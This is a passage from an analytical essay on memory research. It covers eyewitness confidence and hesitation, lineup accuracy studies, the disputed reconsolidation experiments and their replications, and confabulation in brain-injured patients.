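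These results do not contradict Kelley and Lindsay. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) point out that earlier researchers made particular items easier to retrieve and then measured confidence or judgements of truth about them, whereas the difficulty of a free recall task affects more general judgements, such as how good one's memory of childhood is. People seem to be more confident in an answer when it comes to mind readily, but they can easily attribute the strain of compiling a long list to its length.

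One study did find that people judged a suspect less guilty when they had to recall more of the evidence against him. In *Why Were Those Details So Hard for Me to Recall?*, Sheaffer, Goldsmith and Pansky (2018) gave 60 students a murder report containing ten details that incriminated the suspect and ten that suggested he was innocent. Students who had to recall nine incriminating details then rated his guilt at 3.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.0 among those who had to recall three. The researchers think the first group took the difficulty of recalling nine details as a sign that there was little evidence against him.

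This is weaker evidence than the null results. Each group had only 30 students. To sharpen the contrast between the groups, the researchers had first given the nine-detail group an easy memory task and told them they had done very well, while they gave the three-detail group a hard task and told them they were about average. Students who had to find nine details may also have thought about weaker evidence. And the researchers asked how likely the suspect was to be guilty rather than how much the students trusted their memories.

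### Two weeks of repetition

Witnesses usually tell their story more than once. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* examined the effect of retelling through a second interview with all 56 participants, two weeks after the film, which they did not see again. In the meantime, half of them received four emails, two or three days apart, asking them to write down everything they could remember.

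Among these participants, confidence in incorrect statements rose by 6.5 percentage points between the interviews, while confidence in correct statements rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The gap in confidence between correct and incorrect statements therefore shrank by about six points. In the other group, confidence barely changed. Repetition may have had so little effect on correct statements because confidence in them was already high. At the first interview, witnesses rated their confidence at 100% for 61% of their correct statements, compared with 26% of their incorrect ones.

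Cue-utilization theory can explain this inflation even if the memories did not change. Each retelling makes an error easier to produce, and the witness takes that ease as a sign of accuracy. The participants in this study became surer of their mistakes just by writing them down, although nobody told them that they were right, asked them leading questions or let them compare notes.

The retelling also changed what witnesses offered without prompting. When asked to recount the film freely at the second interview, members of the repetition group gave on average 12 more correct details and 5 more incorrect ones than before. About 30% of the added details were wrong, compared with 16% of all free-recall details in the study. The total number of details, including answers to the interviewer's questions, did not clearly increase. These witnesses seem to have volunteered things they would previously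 have mentioned only when asked, so their accounts would have sounded fuller to a listener who heard only the free recall.

Hedges and delays still predicted errors at the second interview, even in the group that had practised. The researchers had expected repetition to make errors sound more like accurate memories, and so make these cues less useful. The difference in hedges and delays between errors and accurate memories did not narrow by a statistically significant amount, but the tests came fairly close to significance (*p* = 0.09), so it may have narrowed modestly.

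Witnesses also showed less effort at the second interview, whether or not they had written anything down in between, and the average effort index fell from 0.57 to 0.45. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the group without practice to struggle more after two weeks. Their main explanation is that the first interview was itself good practice, because participants went through the event freely, then in answer to questions, and then again as they heard their answers read back. People may also have switched to vaguer descriptions, which are easier to give. For example, a witness who can no longer quite picture a green sports jacket can say "a jacket" without hesitating.

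The researchers think that if witnesses keep getting more fluent, effort will eventually stop distinguishing correct memories from incorrect ones. That did not happen within two weeks and four written accounts. But criminal trials often take place months or years after the crime, and by then a witness may have spoken to police, lawyers, relatives and other witnesses. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory may also leave it open to change for a time, though this study did not test that.

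### Confidence at the first lineup

In July 1984 a man raped Jennifer Thompson, a student in North Carolina. When police showed her a set of photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton and saying "I think this is the guy". The police then told her things that confirmed her choice, and she identified Cotton confidently at the trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Thompson's first identification showed the two signs that best predicted errors in the film studies, a long delay and a hedge, but the jury heard neither in her testimony.

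Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, use this case to argue that courts have drawn the wrong lesson from mistaken identifications. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to over 70% of them. In every such case that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, the witness was confident at the trial. Several American courts responded by telling jurors to give confidence little or no weight. Georgia's supreme court, for example, told judges in 2005 to stop inviting jurors to consider how certain a witness was. But in most of Garrett's cases, the witness was unsure when first picking out the innocent person. Wixted and Wells argue that juries might have acquitted many of these defendants if they had known about this early uncertainty and taken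 it seriously.

Their claim is limited to the first test of a witness's memory, under what they call pristine conditions. The lineup must contain only one suspect and several people known to be innocent (called fillers) who look enough like the suspect that he doesn't stand out. The officer running it should not know who the suspect is, and should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness must state her confidence at once, before anyone can react to her choice. They conclude that witnesses who confidently pick the suspect under these conditions are usually right. Low confidence at this stage is a warning sign whether or not the police followed good procedure.

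To assess this claim, researchers consider only witnesses who picked the suspect and count how many of those suspects were guilty. They leave out witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know that fillers are innocent and will not charge them. This measure fits the question a court must decide, which is whether the identified suspect is guilty, but it makes witnesses look more accurate than a count of all their choices would.

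Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, compare an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues with police data from 348 witnesses to robberies in Houston. In the experiment, 6,230 people watched a mock crime from one of five simulated distances. In both datasets, about 97% of high-confidence suspect identifications were correct, assuming that half of the lineups contained the culprit.

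For Houston this figure is an estimate, because nobody knows which suspects were guilty. Wixted and Mickes use a statistical model in which each face matches the witness's memory to some degree, and the witness chooses the best match if it is good enough. The model relies on the fillers, who are known to be innocent. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. The Houston witnesses made 88 high-confidence choices, 71 of suspects and 17 of fillers. If each lineup had five fillers, and an innocent suspect was no more likely to be chosen by mistake than any one filler, witnesses should have chosen at most about one innocent suspect for every five fillers. That would make about 3 of the 71 suspects innocent, for an accuracy of about 95%.

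The result also depends on the lineups being fair. If innocent suspects attracted twice as many mistaken choices as the average filler, about 7 of the 71 would be innocent and accuracy would drop to 90%. Several researchers have raised this worry about Houston. For instance, a witness might already have seen the suspect's photograph on social media, or the police might have chosen the suspect because he resembled a published image of the culprit.

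Wixted and Mickes have two replies. First, 48 people who had not seen the crimes read the witnesses' descriptions and tried to pick out the suspects, and they did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the descriptions did not make the suspects stand out, but the test could not detect whether a witness had seen the suspect's face online. Second, Wixted and Mickes refitted their model to allow for bias against innocent suspects and found no sign of it. The second reply covers more kinds of bias but depends on a model fitted to a small number of real cases.

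The estimated accuracy also depends on the share of suspects who are guilty. Wixted and Mickes estimate that only 35% of the Houston lineups contained the culprit. If confident identifications are 97% accurate when half of the suspects are guilty, they raise the odds of guilt from even to about 32 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 32. At 35%, the prior odds are 0.54 to 1, so the odds after a confident identification are about 17 to 1, or 95%. A confident identification is therefore less likely to be correct if police put people into lineups on slight suspicion. The accuracy of low-confidence identifications falls even more.

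In Ayala and colleagues' experiment, high-confidence identifications stayed very accurate at most distances, but their accuracy fell to 89% at 210 feet. The share of participants who made one fell from 33% at 10 feet to less than 3% at 210 feet. Wixted and Mickes think that witnesses know when they had a bad view and so demand a closer match before they say they are sure. If so, witnesses are correcting their confidence based on what they believe about memory.

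Witnesses don't always lower their confidence enough after a poor view. In an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, 97% of confident suspect identifications were right when people had watched from 3 metres, but only 63% at 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes stress that just 19 of the 1,194 people at the longer distance confidently identified a suspect, which makes the 63% very imprecise and suggests that such errors may be uncommon in practice. But jurors in a given trial already know that the witness was confident, so how often such witnesses are right after a poor view matters much more to them than how rare they are.

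In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) tried to make the crime more realistic by having 842 children and 213 adults watch a theft through virtual reality headsets. The culprits were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Memory was weak in both age groups, even after the longer view, and high confidence did not predict high accuracy. The result is more informative about children than adults, because too few adults made a confident identification for the researchers to plot how accuracy changed with confidence.

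The disagreement is partly about what counts as accurate enough. Moore and colleagues take Wixted and Wells's phrase "remarkably accurate" to mean at least 95% correct. At 210 feet, 89% of confident identifications were correct, which fails that standard, but Wixted and Mickes call the same result far above chance. Both descriptions are fair, but if one in nine confident identifications is wrong, a court should not convict on such an identification alone.

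Police also use showups, in which they show the witness a single person instead of a lineup. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) includes an analysis of real cases from two American police agencies. Independent evidence tended to be stronger against people identified by more confident witnesses, but it was not meaningfully stronger at the highest level of confidence than at the second-highest. These results are encouraging for the use of confidence in ordinary police work, although a confident witness may lead the police to look harder for evidence against the person she picked.

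Wixted and Wells accept that some police forces have not adopted the procedures on which their conclusions depend. In a commentary published with the review, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) welcomed the findings as important. Other commentators, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, went further. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they argued that confidence can indicate accuracy even under poorer conditions, and that jurors may learn more from a witness's confidence than from whether the police followed the recommended procedure. That seems too optimistic for a lineup in which the suspect stands out, since Wixted and Wells find that unfair lineups seriously reduce the accuracy of even confident witnesses.

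Here too, hesitation can provide information beyond a witness's stated confidence. Moore and colleagues list exceptions to Wixted and Wells's claim, including a finding by Grabman and colleagues that confident witnesses who were slow to decide fell short of that 95% standard. Police who record only the witness's stated confidence would miss the delay, while a video of the identification would capture both.

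## The two-list reminder experiment and memory reconsolidation

The Stockholm witnesses who repeatedly wrote down what they had seen became surer of their errors, perhaps only because practice made the errors easier to produce. The stronger claim of reconsolidation theory is that recalling a memory can make the stored memory itself unstable, so the brain has to store it again and may store something different. People sometimes reason that if every recall rewrites a memory, a story someone tells well because they have told it often must be corrupted.

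### How a stored memory could become unstable

A new memory is fragile at first. Over the following hours the brain makes lasting changes to the connections between nerve cells, a process that researchers call consolidation. An electric shock to the brain or certain drugs can prevent consolidation if they come soon enough, but usually have no effect later. Reconsolidation theory adds that a reminder can make the memory fragile again:

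1. A reminder reactivates a memory that has already consolidated.
2. For a limited time the memory is unstable, and a drug or new information can weaken it, strengthen it or add to it.
3. The brain stabilises the memory again, in its old form or a new one. In experiments on rats' fear memories, the unstable period seems to last six hours at most.

Elsey, Van Ast and Kindt (2018), in *Human memory reconsolidation*, trace the idea to a 1968 experiment by Misanin, Miller and Lewis. Rats lost an established fear if they received an electroconvulsive shock just after a reminder of it, but not after the shock alone. Few researchers pursued the finding until Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux published a similar experiment in 2000.

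The researchers first taught rats that a tone came with a shock to the feet. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes how they played the tone again a day later and then injected anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into the amygdala, a brain region critical for fear memory. The next day, these rats froze much less when they heard the tone. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone first were as afraid as before. According to *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory*, the rats still showed their fear four hours after the injection but had lost most of it by 24 hours, and an injection six hours after the reminder had no effect. The drug therefore seems to have stopped the brain from storing the memory again, rather than erasing it immediately.

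Researchers cannot give people such drugs, so they usually follow the reminder with new learning and look for changes in what people later recall. Elsey and colleagues list four results that would fit reconsolidation:

- The new learning changes the memory only if a reminder came before it.
- It has no such effect once the unstable period is over.
- It changes the memory that the reminder reactivated, and not other memories.
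- The change appears at a later test but not straight away.

They stress that even all four together would not prove that reconsolidation had occurred if another process could produce the same behaviour.

### Two sets of twenty objects

Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, were the first to report such changes in people's memory for events. Students at the University of Arizona came to the laboratory on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Friday. On Monday an experimenter took 20 unrelated objects, such as a balloon, a key and a teabag, out of a bag and put them one by one into a blue basket. The students then recalled as many as they could. They repeated this until they could name at least 17 or had tried four times.

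On Wednesday, 12 of the students met the same experimenter in the same room. The experimenter showed them the empty basket, asked what they had done with it, and stopped them if they began to name objects. Another 12 students went to a different room, where a new experimenter did not mention Monday. Both groups then learned a second set of 20 objects, including an apple, a comb and a zipper. This time the students saw all the objects at once, so that the task would not remind them of Monday. A third group of 12 had no session on Wednesday.

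On Friday everyone tried to recall Monday's objects. The three groups did about equally well, so neither the reminder nor the second set had measurably damaged memory for the first. But the students who had seen the basket also named many of Wednesday's objects, while the others named few. The researchers' test statistic implies that a randomly chosen student from the reminded group would have more of these intrusions than one from the unreminded group about 86% of the time.

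Hupbach and colleagues concluded that the reminder had made the memory of Monday open to change and that the new objects had become part of it. They ran two more experiments, with 36 and 24 new students, to check.

| Experiment | What students recalled | When | Intrusions from the other set after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday's objects | Friday | Many |
| 2 | Monday's objects | Wednesday, just after learning the second set | Few |
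| 3 | Wednesday's objects | Friday | Few, about one object in 20 |

In the second experiment the intrusions took time to develop, as the rats' loss of fear did. The third shows that the reminder affected only the older memory. Together the experiments produced three of the four results on Elsey and colleagues' list. Nobody learned the second set hours or days after seeing the basket, so the experiments did not test whether the effect disappears when people learn it after the unstable period.

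The design also has a weakness. Besides getting the reminder, the reminded students, unlike the others, learned both sets of objects in the same room with the same experimenter.

### A changed memory or a confused source

Source monitoring is working out where a memory came from. The students who named a comb on Friday had seen one in the laboratory, but they may have misjudged which day they saw it. In that case, they had trouble telling two memories apart, but neither memory had overwritten the other.

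Hupbach and colleagues rejected this explanation because the errors ran in one direction. A student who was unsure which object belonged to which day should have put Monday's objects into Wednesday's set as often as the reverse. If anything, Monday's objects should have been harder to place because students had learned them earlier.

Their argument works against general confusion between the lists, but not against the temporal context model, which Sederberg and colleagues applied to these results in 2011. In this model, people store each item together with their mental context at the time, and returning to that context later helps them retrieve the item. The basket made students think of Monday while they were learning Wednesday's objects, so those objects became linked to both days. Monday's objects were linked mainly to Monday because students had learned them before Wednesday's session.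 When students later thought back to Monday, they remembered both sets, but when they thought back to Wednesday, they remembered mostly the second set. In this model, the errors run in one direction even though the original memory never changed. *Contextual prediction errors reorganize naturalistic episodic memories in time* offers another explanation for the asymmetry. People may need less evidence before they report a memory of something surprising, so they mistakenly include it when recalling older events that share its context.

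In a later paper, *Episodic memory reconsolidation*, Hupbach's group showed people objects and asked when they had seen them. People without a reminder made very few mistakes, but those who had received a reminder misattributed objects from the second set to the first. This makes it unlikely that the students in the first study were just calling out every object they could think of. It does not settle the dispute, because someone whose memory of Monday had changed and someone who had confused the two days would both answer "Monday".

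A better test changes something that should matter under only one of the theories. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, varied people's moods. New information should come out in any mood if it has become part of the stored memory, but only in matching moods if recalling it depends on returning to a shared mental state. They found intrusions of the new material only when mood was the same in every session, which counts against reconsolidation. Defenders of reconsolidation would still have to explain why a change of mood at the final test should matter, even if a different mood on the second day made the reminder too weak to reactivate the memory.

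Sinclair and Barense (2018), in *Surprise and destabilize*, varied how surprising the reminder was. They drew on rodent research suggesting that a memory becomes unstable when a reminder leads the animal to expect something that does not happen, a mismatch called a prediction error. In the first study, 48 people watched videos that each told a story leading to an outcome. The next day the researchers played the videos again, in some cases stopping them just before the outcome, and then showed a new set. The interruptions made people more likely to form false memories by mixing details from the new videos into their memories of the old ones.

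In the second study, a separate sample of 408 people rated how surprising the videos were when they stopped early. The videos rated more surprising had produced more false memories. This is hard to explain by shared context alone, because a video that stops early should bring back the first day about as well as one that plays to the end. The third study, with 24 people, tested predictions that differ between reconsolidation theory and the temporal context model. The false memories depended on the passage of time as reconsolidation theory predicts.

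These studies are the best evidence that something like reconsolidation affects people's memories of events, but the deciding one was small. Elsey and colleagues also point out that accounts based on context can explain why an effect appears only after a delay. An interruption may also do more than make an old memory unstable, such as making people pay closer attention to whatever they see next. A brain-imaging follow-up by Sinclair, Manalili and colleagues (2021), *Prediction errors disrupt hippocampal representations and update episodic memories*, linked surprise to disrupted activity in the hippocampus, which is essential for memories of events. That strengthens the case that surprise matters, though the brain could respond to surprise by forming a second memory as well as by revising the first.

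Animal research does not clearly favour revision either. The 2005 paper *Linking New Information to a Reactivated Memory Requires Consolidation and Not Reconsolidation Mechanisms* reached the conclusion in its title. If the same is true of people, participants may have memorised Wednesday's objects through ordinary new learning, even if their memory of Monday became unstable.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

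Some of the best-known human evidence for reconsolidation comes from a 2003 study of a simple motor skill by Matthew Walker and colleagues. Sixteen people learned to tap a five-digit sequence such as 4-1-3-2-4 on a keyboard. The next day they practised it briefly and then learned a second sequence. On the third day their accuracy on the first sequence was about 57% lower than the day before. People who didn't practise the first sequence again before learning the second did not show this decline.

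In *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) repeated the study four times, with 16 people each time. They used their own software first and then the original researchers', and tried to make the task harder in the last two attempts. On average, accuracy fell by less than 1% and speed rose by about 4%.

The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are under two hypotheses. Across the four replication attempts, the accuracy results were 5.7 times as likely if there was no effect as under the reconsolidation hypothesis. When the researchers added an estimate of the original result, the figure dropped to 2.1. The replications are therefore strong evidence against a drop in accuracy as large as the original study's, but fairly weak evidence that there is no effect at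 all.

Three further experiments, with 48 people in total, used strings of ten digits or letters, similar to phone numbers and passwords. On the third day, people who had recalled the first string before learning the second scored 0.64 for similarity to the correct string, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for people who had not recalled it. The difference was not statistically significant and went in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. However, the reminder included another look at the correct string, and this extra study could have hidden a small harmful effect of reactivating the memory.

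Walker and his co-author Robert Stickgold replied that the replications differed from their study in ways that might matter, such as the participants' ages, the time of day and some of the instructions. Hardwicke and Shanks answered in *Reply to Walker and Stickgold* that age and time of day had no appreciable relationship with the results. The instructions were changed only in the last two attempts, so the changes could not explain why the first two failed. Walker and Stickgold also cited two independent replications, but in those studies performance improved slightly overnight instead of getting worse.

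Walker and Stickgold made a better point when they estimated that their own study had only a 69% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had reported. A similar study would therefore miss it almost one time in three, which could easily explain one failure to find the effect. But four independent studies would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31). If the effect exists, it is probably smaller than originally reported.

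Tests with memories of pictures, objects and films are more relevant to testimony than tests with tapping sequences. Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, tried to repeat a 2013 study by Wichert and colleagues. They showed 96 people emotional and neutral pictures. A week later, one group recalled the pictures and then learned new ones, while the comparison groups included people who did only one of these. The researchers reproduced some of the earlier findings. But FORRT's *Updating of episodic memories depends on the strength of new learning after memory reactivation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports no substantial support for the crucial difference between new learning after a reminder and new learning alone.

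*Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive* (Levy, Mika and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that compared each person's memory for pictures of objects with and without a reminder before the new learning, rather than comparing separate groups. The forced-choice test left no room for intrusions from the new material, so it measured the strength of the original memory. The reminder had no effect on accuracy, speed, the sense of recollection or confidence, and Bayesian analyses supported the absence of an effect.

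*Metamemory ratings predict long-term changes in reactivated episodic memories* used films and included the comparison missing from the 2007 experiments. Some people learned new material straight after a reminder, some a day after the reminder, and some without a reminder. On average, memory for the original film declined by similar amounts in all three groups.

Some replications have succeeded, mostly in finding intrusions. Hupbach's group found the same pattern in children aged five and nine, and reminded adults again produced intrusions in the control condition of *When Forgetting Preserves Memory*. In *Post-retrieval Distortions of Self-Referential Negative Memory*, people who imagined themselves in negative situations later recalled more false material if they had both a reminder and new learning than if they had only one of the two. A 2017 meta-analysis of episodic memory studies by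 Scully, Napper and Hupbach found that new learning after a reminder reliably increased intrusions. But in *Acute Exercise on Memory Reconsolidation*, another two-list experiment, the number of intrusions did not differ between groups.

Intrusions are thus easier to reproduce than damage to the original memory. This is a difficulty for reconsolidation theory, because simply confusing which list an item came from would also produce intrusions. Such confusion would be a weaker explanation for a loss of the original memory.

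One study did find such a loss in memories from people's own lives. In *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) had people recall neutral and emotional experiences and then memorise a story. A week later, their memory for the neutral experiences was worse, while learning the story without first recalling the experiences had no effect. Their memory for the emotional experiences was unimpaired, so the result offers little reason to think a victim's memory of an assault would suffer in the same way.

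Defenders of the theory can explain many failures by saying that the memory never became unstable. There is evidence that memories become unstable only under certain conditions. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* reviews studies in crabs, rats and people in which a reminder had to contain some surprise, but not so much that the brain treated it as a separate event. However, researchers risk naming the missing condition only after an experiment has failed. Hardwicke and colleagues note, for instance, that Walker's participants practised the whole sequence as their reminder. If surprise is necessary, it is unclear why the original study worked.

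Another research team tested the role of surprise directly and could not reproduce its own earlier result. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022), the team taught people a fear and then gave them a reminder with no surprise, one surprise or several. Everyone then took propranolol, a drug that dampens the effects of adrenaline. According to the theory, only the group with a single surprise should have lost its fear by the next day, but the team found no evidence of this. The comparison groups did not show the expected pattern of fear either, which makes the result hard to interpret.

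### Whether retelling corrupts a memory

The popular argument holds only if recalling an event makes the memory unstable, the instability makes the memory less accurate, and fluent speakers' memories have been damaged most.

Recall does not make every memory unstable. If surprise is necessary, telling a familiar story to a friend may have no such effect. *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation* (Heinbockel, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers scanned the brains of about 60 people as they learned pairs of words and pictures, recalled some of the pictures a day later and took a final test the day after that. Some took yohimbine, a drug that raises levels of the stress chemical noradrenaline, timed to act after they had recalled the pictures. The drug impaired later memory only for pictures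 that people had recalled both correctly and with strong activity in the hippocampus and related areas. The researchers add that the effect did not require people to reactivate the original memory trace, and they leave open whether recall changes an old memory or creates a new one that competes with it.

Making a memory unstable does not necessarily make it worse. Hupbach and colleagues say that the theory does not predict the direction of change, and their reminded students recalled as many of Monday's objects as the other students did. *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* reports that repeated reactivation strengthened memories of facts. There is also a lot of older evidence that practising recall helps people remember. In the two-list experiment, the errors came from the second set of objects, so they could not have occurred without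 it. By analogy, what a witness reads or hears around the time of a retelling may matter more than the retelling itself.

The inference from fluency to a corrupted memory is the weakest step in the argument. Fluency would be a sign of error only if its likelihood ratio fell below 1, which would require rehearsal to make errors more fluent than accurate memories. None of these experiments shows that. In the Stockholm study, pauses and hedges were still associated with errors after four written accounts. A juror may have good reason to give a story's polish little weight, but not to count it against the witness.

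Recalling a memory could change it even if reconsolidation theory is wrong. In *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations* (2025), Rugg and Renoult describe how a person may store a memory again after retrieving it, along with general knowledge and other details that came to mind at the time. After several rounds, the brain's record may date from the last retelling rather than the event. Rugg and Renoult still count this as a memory of the event if an unbroken causal chain links it to the event. They treat intrusions from another list as true memories that the person attributes to the wrong occasion.

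On either view, the person may notice nothing wrong. If the brain has replaced the old memory with a revised one, the person has no earlier version to compare it with. If the person has confused two sources, both memories are real and both may be vivid. Rugg and Renoult accept that even imagined events can feel just like remembered ones. The two-list experiments mostly counted errors and did not ask participants how those errors felt. The Challenger study is better evidence here, because its students trusted their current story over their own handwritten accounts. A witness who speaks sincerely and without hesitation may therefore still be telling an altered story.

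The choice between the theories matters more to an interviewer who wants to recover the original memory. If the witness has confused two occasions, a good question about where she saw each detail might help her separate them, but no question can bring back the first version if her brain has overwritten it. The Challenger interviewers tried several kinds of cue and recovered nothing. This does not show that the original memories were gone, because a memory can survive even when every cue fails to retrieve it.

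## Patients who confabulate, and how confabulation is defined

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes two women who insisted on false beliefs despite all the evidence around them. One, a retired psychiatrist, was in hospital after an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, had burst near the front of her brain. She believed that she worked at the hospital, and she repeatedly left therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. The other, a young lawyer with an inflammation of the brain, was convinced that she was due in court and searched desperately for her files.

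Doctors call this confabulation, which means giving a false account, usually of one's own life, without meaning to deceive anyone. Both women had the typical form of a syndrome in which patients have amnesia, don't know the date or where they are, act on false ideas and defend their actions with stories that seem invented. Like the Challenger students, the women trusted false memories over good evidence, but they were wrong about their lives that day rather than about one morning years earlier.

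"Confabulation" began as a term for memory disorders. People now also use it for the reasons that healthy people invent for their choices and for the errors of language models. Doctors and philosophers disagree about what it means even when it is applied to memory disorders.

### Answers to questions and beliefs that patients act on

The neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba asked a patient known as SD, who had a severe head injury, what he had done the day before. SD replied that he had won a running race and received as a prize "a piece of meat which was put on my right knee". Michaelian (2016) explains in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* that the story drew on SD's own past, since he used to run and had hurt that knee in a race years before the interview.

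SD's confabulation was provoked, meaning he produced it in answer to a question. The psychiatrist's was spontaneous, because nobody had asked her about any patients. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* links spontaneous confabulation to frontal lobe damage. Researchers can measure provoked confabulation with a standard set of questions, but they mostly learn about the spontaneous kind from the patient's history.

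Schnider divides confabulations more finely, into four kinds, which Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, summarises:

- Intrusions are occasional distortions when someone recalls a story in a memory test.
- Momentary confabulations are false but plausible remarks in conversation.
- Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical and have no basis in reality.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations are those that patients act on, together with amnesia and disorientation.

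Listeners can see that something is wrong with a story like SD's. But the first two kinds of confabulation can be coherent and commonplace, and patients often stick to them for a long time. For example, a mother may say correctly that she has children but forget that they have grown up and left home. A stranger would find nothing odd in what she said about them, so a coherent story may still be a confabulation.

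### Why patients confabulate

In several studies cited in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, confabulating patients did not make up an answer when asked what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. Healthy people also normally answer "I don't know" to such questions. These results count against the view, once held by doctors, that patients make up stories to fill gaps in their memory and avoid embarrassment. If that were so, patients should invent an answer to any question they cannot answer. One plausible explanation for the results is that a patient confabulates only when something comes to mind, and nothing does for a random date.

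Other researchers suspect wishful thinking, because the false memories often have pleasant content. Neisser explained John Dean's invented compliments in much the same way. But some patients confabulate unpleasant events, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation.

Schnider argues instead that the brain normally filters out memories and thoughts that have nothing to do with the present, and that his patients have lost this filter. The psychiatrist had real memories of seeing patients. In his view, when such a memory came to mind, she took it as a fact about that afternoon.

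To test this, his group showed people a long series of pictures and had them say whether each one had already appeared in the series. They then ran the test again with the same pictures. In the first run, people can say yes to any picture that looks familiar. In the second, every picture looks familiar, so they have to sense whether they saw it in the current run or only in the earlier one. Healthy people made very few errors, even when the runs were only a minute apart. Other amnesic patients did as well in later runs as in the first. But patients who confused reality increasingly said yes to pictures that had not yet appeared in the current run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes.

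Poor memory alone cannot explain these errors, because the other amnesic patients kept up their performance. Patients who made more of the errors were also more disoriented. When patients recovered the ability to do the test, they also stopped confabulating and acting on false ideas. This is better evidence than a difference between groups because it comes from changes in the same people, but a more general recovery of the brain could still explain both changes.

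According to the theory, the psychiatrist was not put off when she never found her patients because her capacity for extinction was impaired. Extinction is learning to give up an expectation that no longer comes true. In monkeys, damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eye sockets, specifically impairs extinction. Schnider says that every patient described so far with this syndrome and a clearly limited injury had damage there or in regions directly connected to it. His group had amnesic patients predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching when the target stopped appearing on the expected face.

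According to the rival theory, associated with Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa, patients confabulate because they fail to search and check their memories properly. Someone who tries to recall last weekend has to look for the right memories and reject those that don't belong. A patient who does this badly may accept whatever comes to mind. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists both researchers among those who explain confabulation as a failure to monitor retrieved memories. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that patients lose the "feeling of rightness" that people ordinarily use to evaluate a memory.

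The site of the damage and patients' certainty both lend some support to this view. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of people with brain injuries, describes patients who narrate events that never happened, typically with conviction. Researchers have traced confabulation to damage in the rear of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and nearby structures. We can't use this evidence to choose between the theories, because Schnider's evidence points to much the same part of the brain.

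Schnider's picture test is more helpful. It resembles tasks in which people deliberately work out where a memory came from, yet performance on those tasks does not predict who will confabulate and act on it. This counts against explaining confabulation as a failure of deliberate checking. It counts less against Gilboa's proposal, because a feeling of rightness need not involve deliberate thought. Schnider's theory and the search theory may also apply to different patients. Schnider's evidence comes from people who act on their confabulations, whereas *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* associates the search theory particularly with provoked confabulations. A faulty search that combined pieces of different events seems a more natural explanation for SD's prize of meat, which was not an old habit that he mistook for a current one.

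### How easy and certain a confabulation should feel

Both theories are about memory rather than speech, so any implications for fluency are inferences. Schnider's theory implies that false ideas should come as easily as true ones. When his group recorded healthy people's brain activity during the picture test, the signal that marked a picture as not belonging to the current run appeared after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signals related to recognition appeared only after 400 to 600 milliseconds. If patients lack the earlier step, an idea already seems current when they become aware of it, and they have no reason to pause or say "I think".

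Telling the story might then make the confabulation worse. Schnider proposes that after the brain recognises a thought, it stores the thought again with a label marking it as real or imagined. Without the filter, it would store imagined events as real ones. His group has seen confabulating patients recall events as if they had lived through them, when they had only talked about them.

The search theory also predicts high confidence, but it allows for more hesitation. When a question strongly suggests a wrong answer, a patient who doesn't check that answer should give it quickly and confidently. A patient with some checking ability left might still hesitate or take the answer back. Researchers could test this by counting pauses and hedges in patients' true and false statements, as the Stockholm group did with healthy witnesses.

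Doctors' reports about confidence fit both theories. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial report, describes confabulators as having a strong feeling of rightness and resisting the truth when confronted with it. Gilboa, by contrast, claims that they have lost that feeling. The two accounts are compatible if patients still have the feeling but it no longer depends on whether the memory is a good one.

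These descriptions show that patients are often sure of false statements, but not how sure the same patients are of true ones, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from them. If patients are equally sure of both, a listener cannot use their confidence to tell true statements from false ones.

### Defining confabulation by falsity

Most definitions require that the account be false and that the patient not intend to deceive. Bernecker objects that a confabulation can be true by luck. He cites an imagined patient who has no access to facts about his own life but happens to give his correct age. He also describes a hypochondriac who "remembers" having had thyroid cancer, with little or no evidence, and who did have a cancer that nobody detected.

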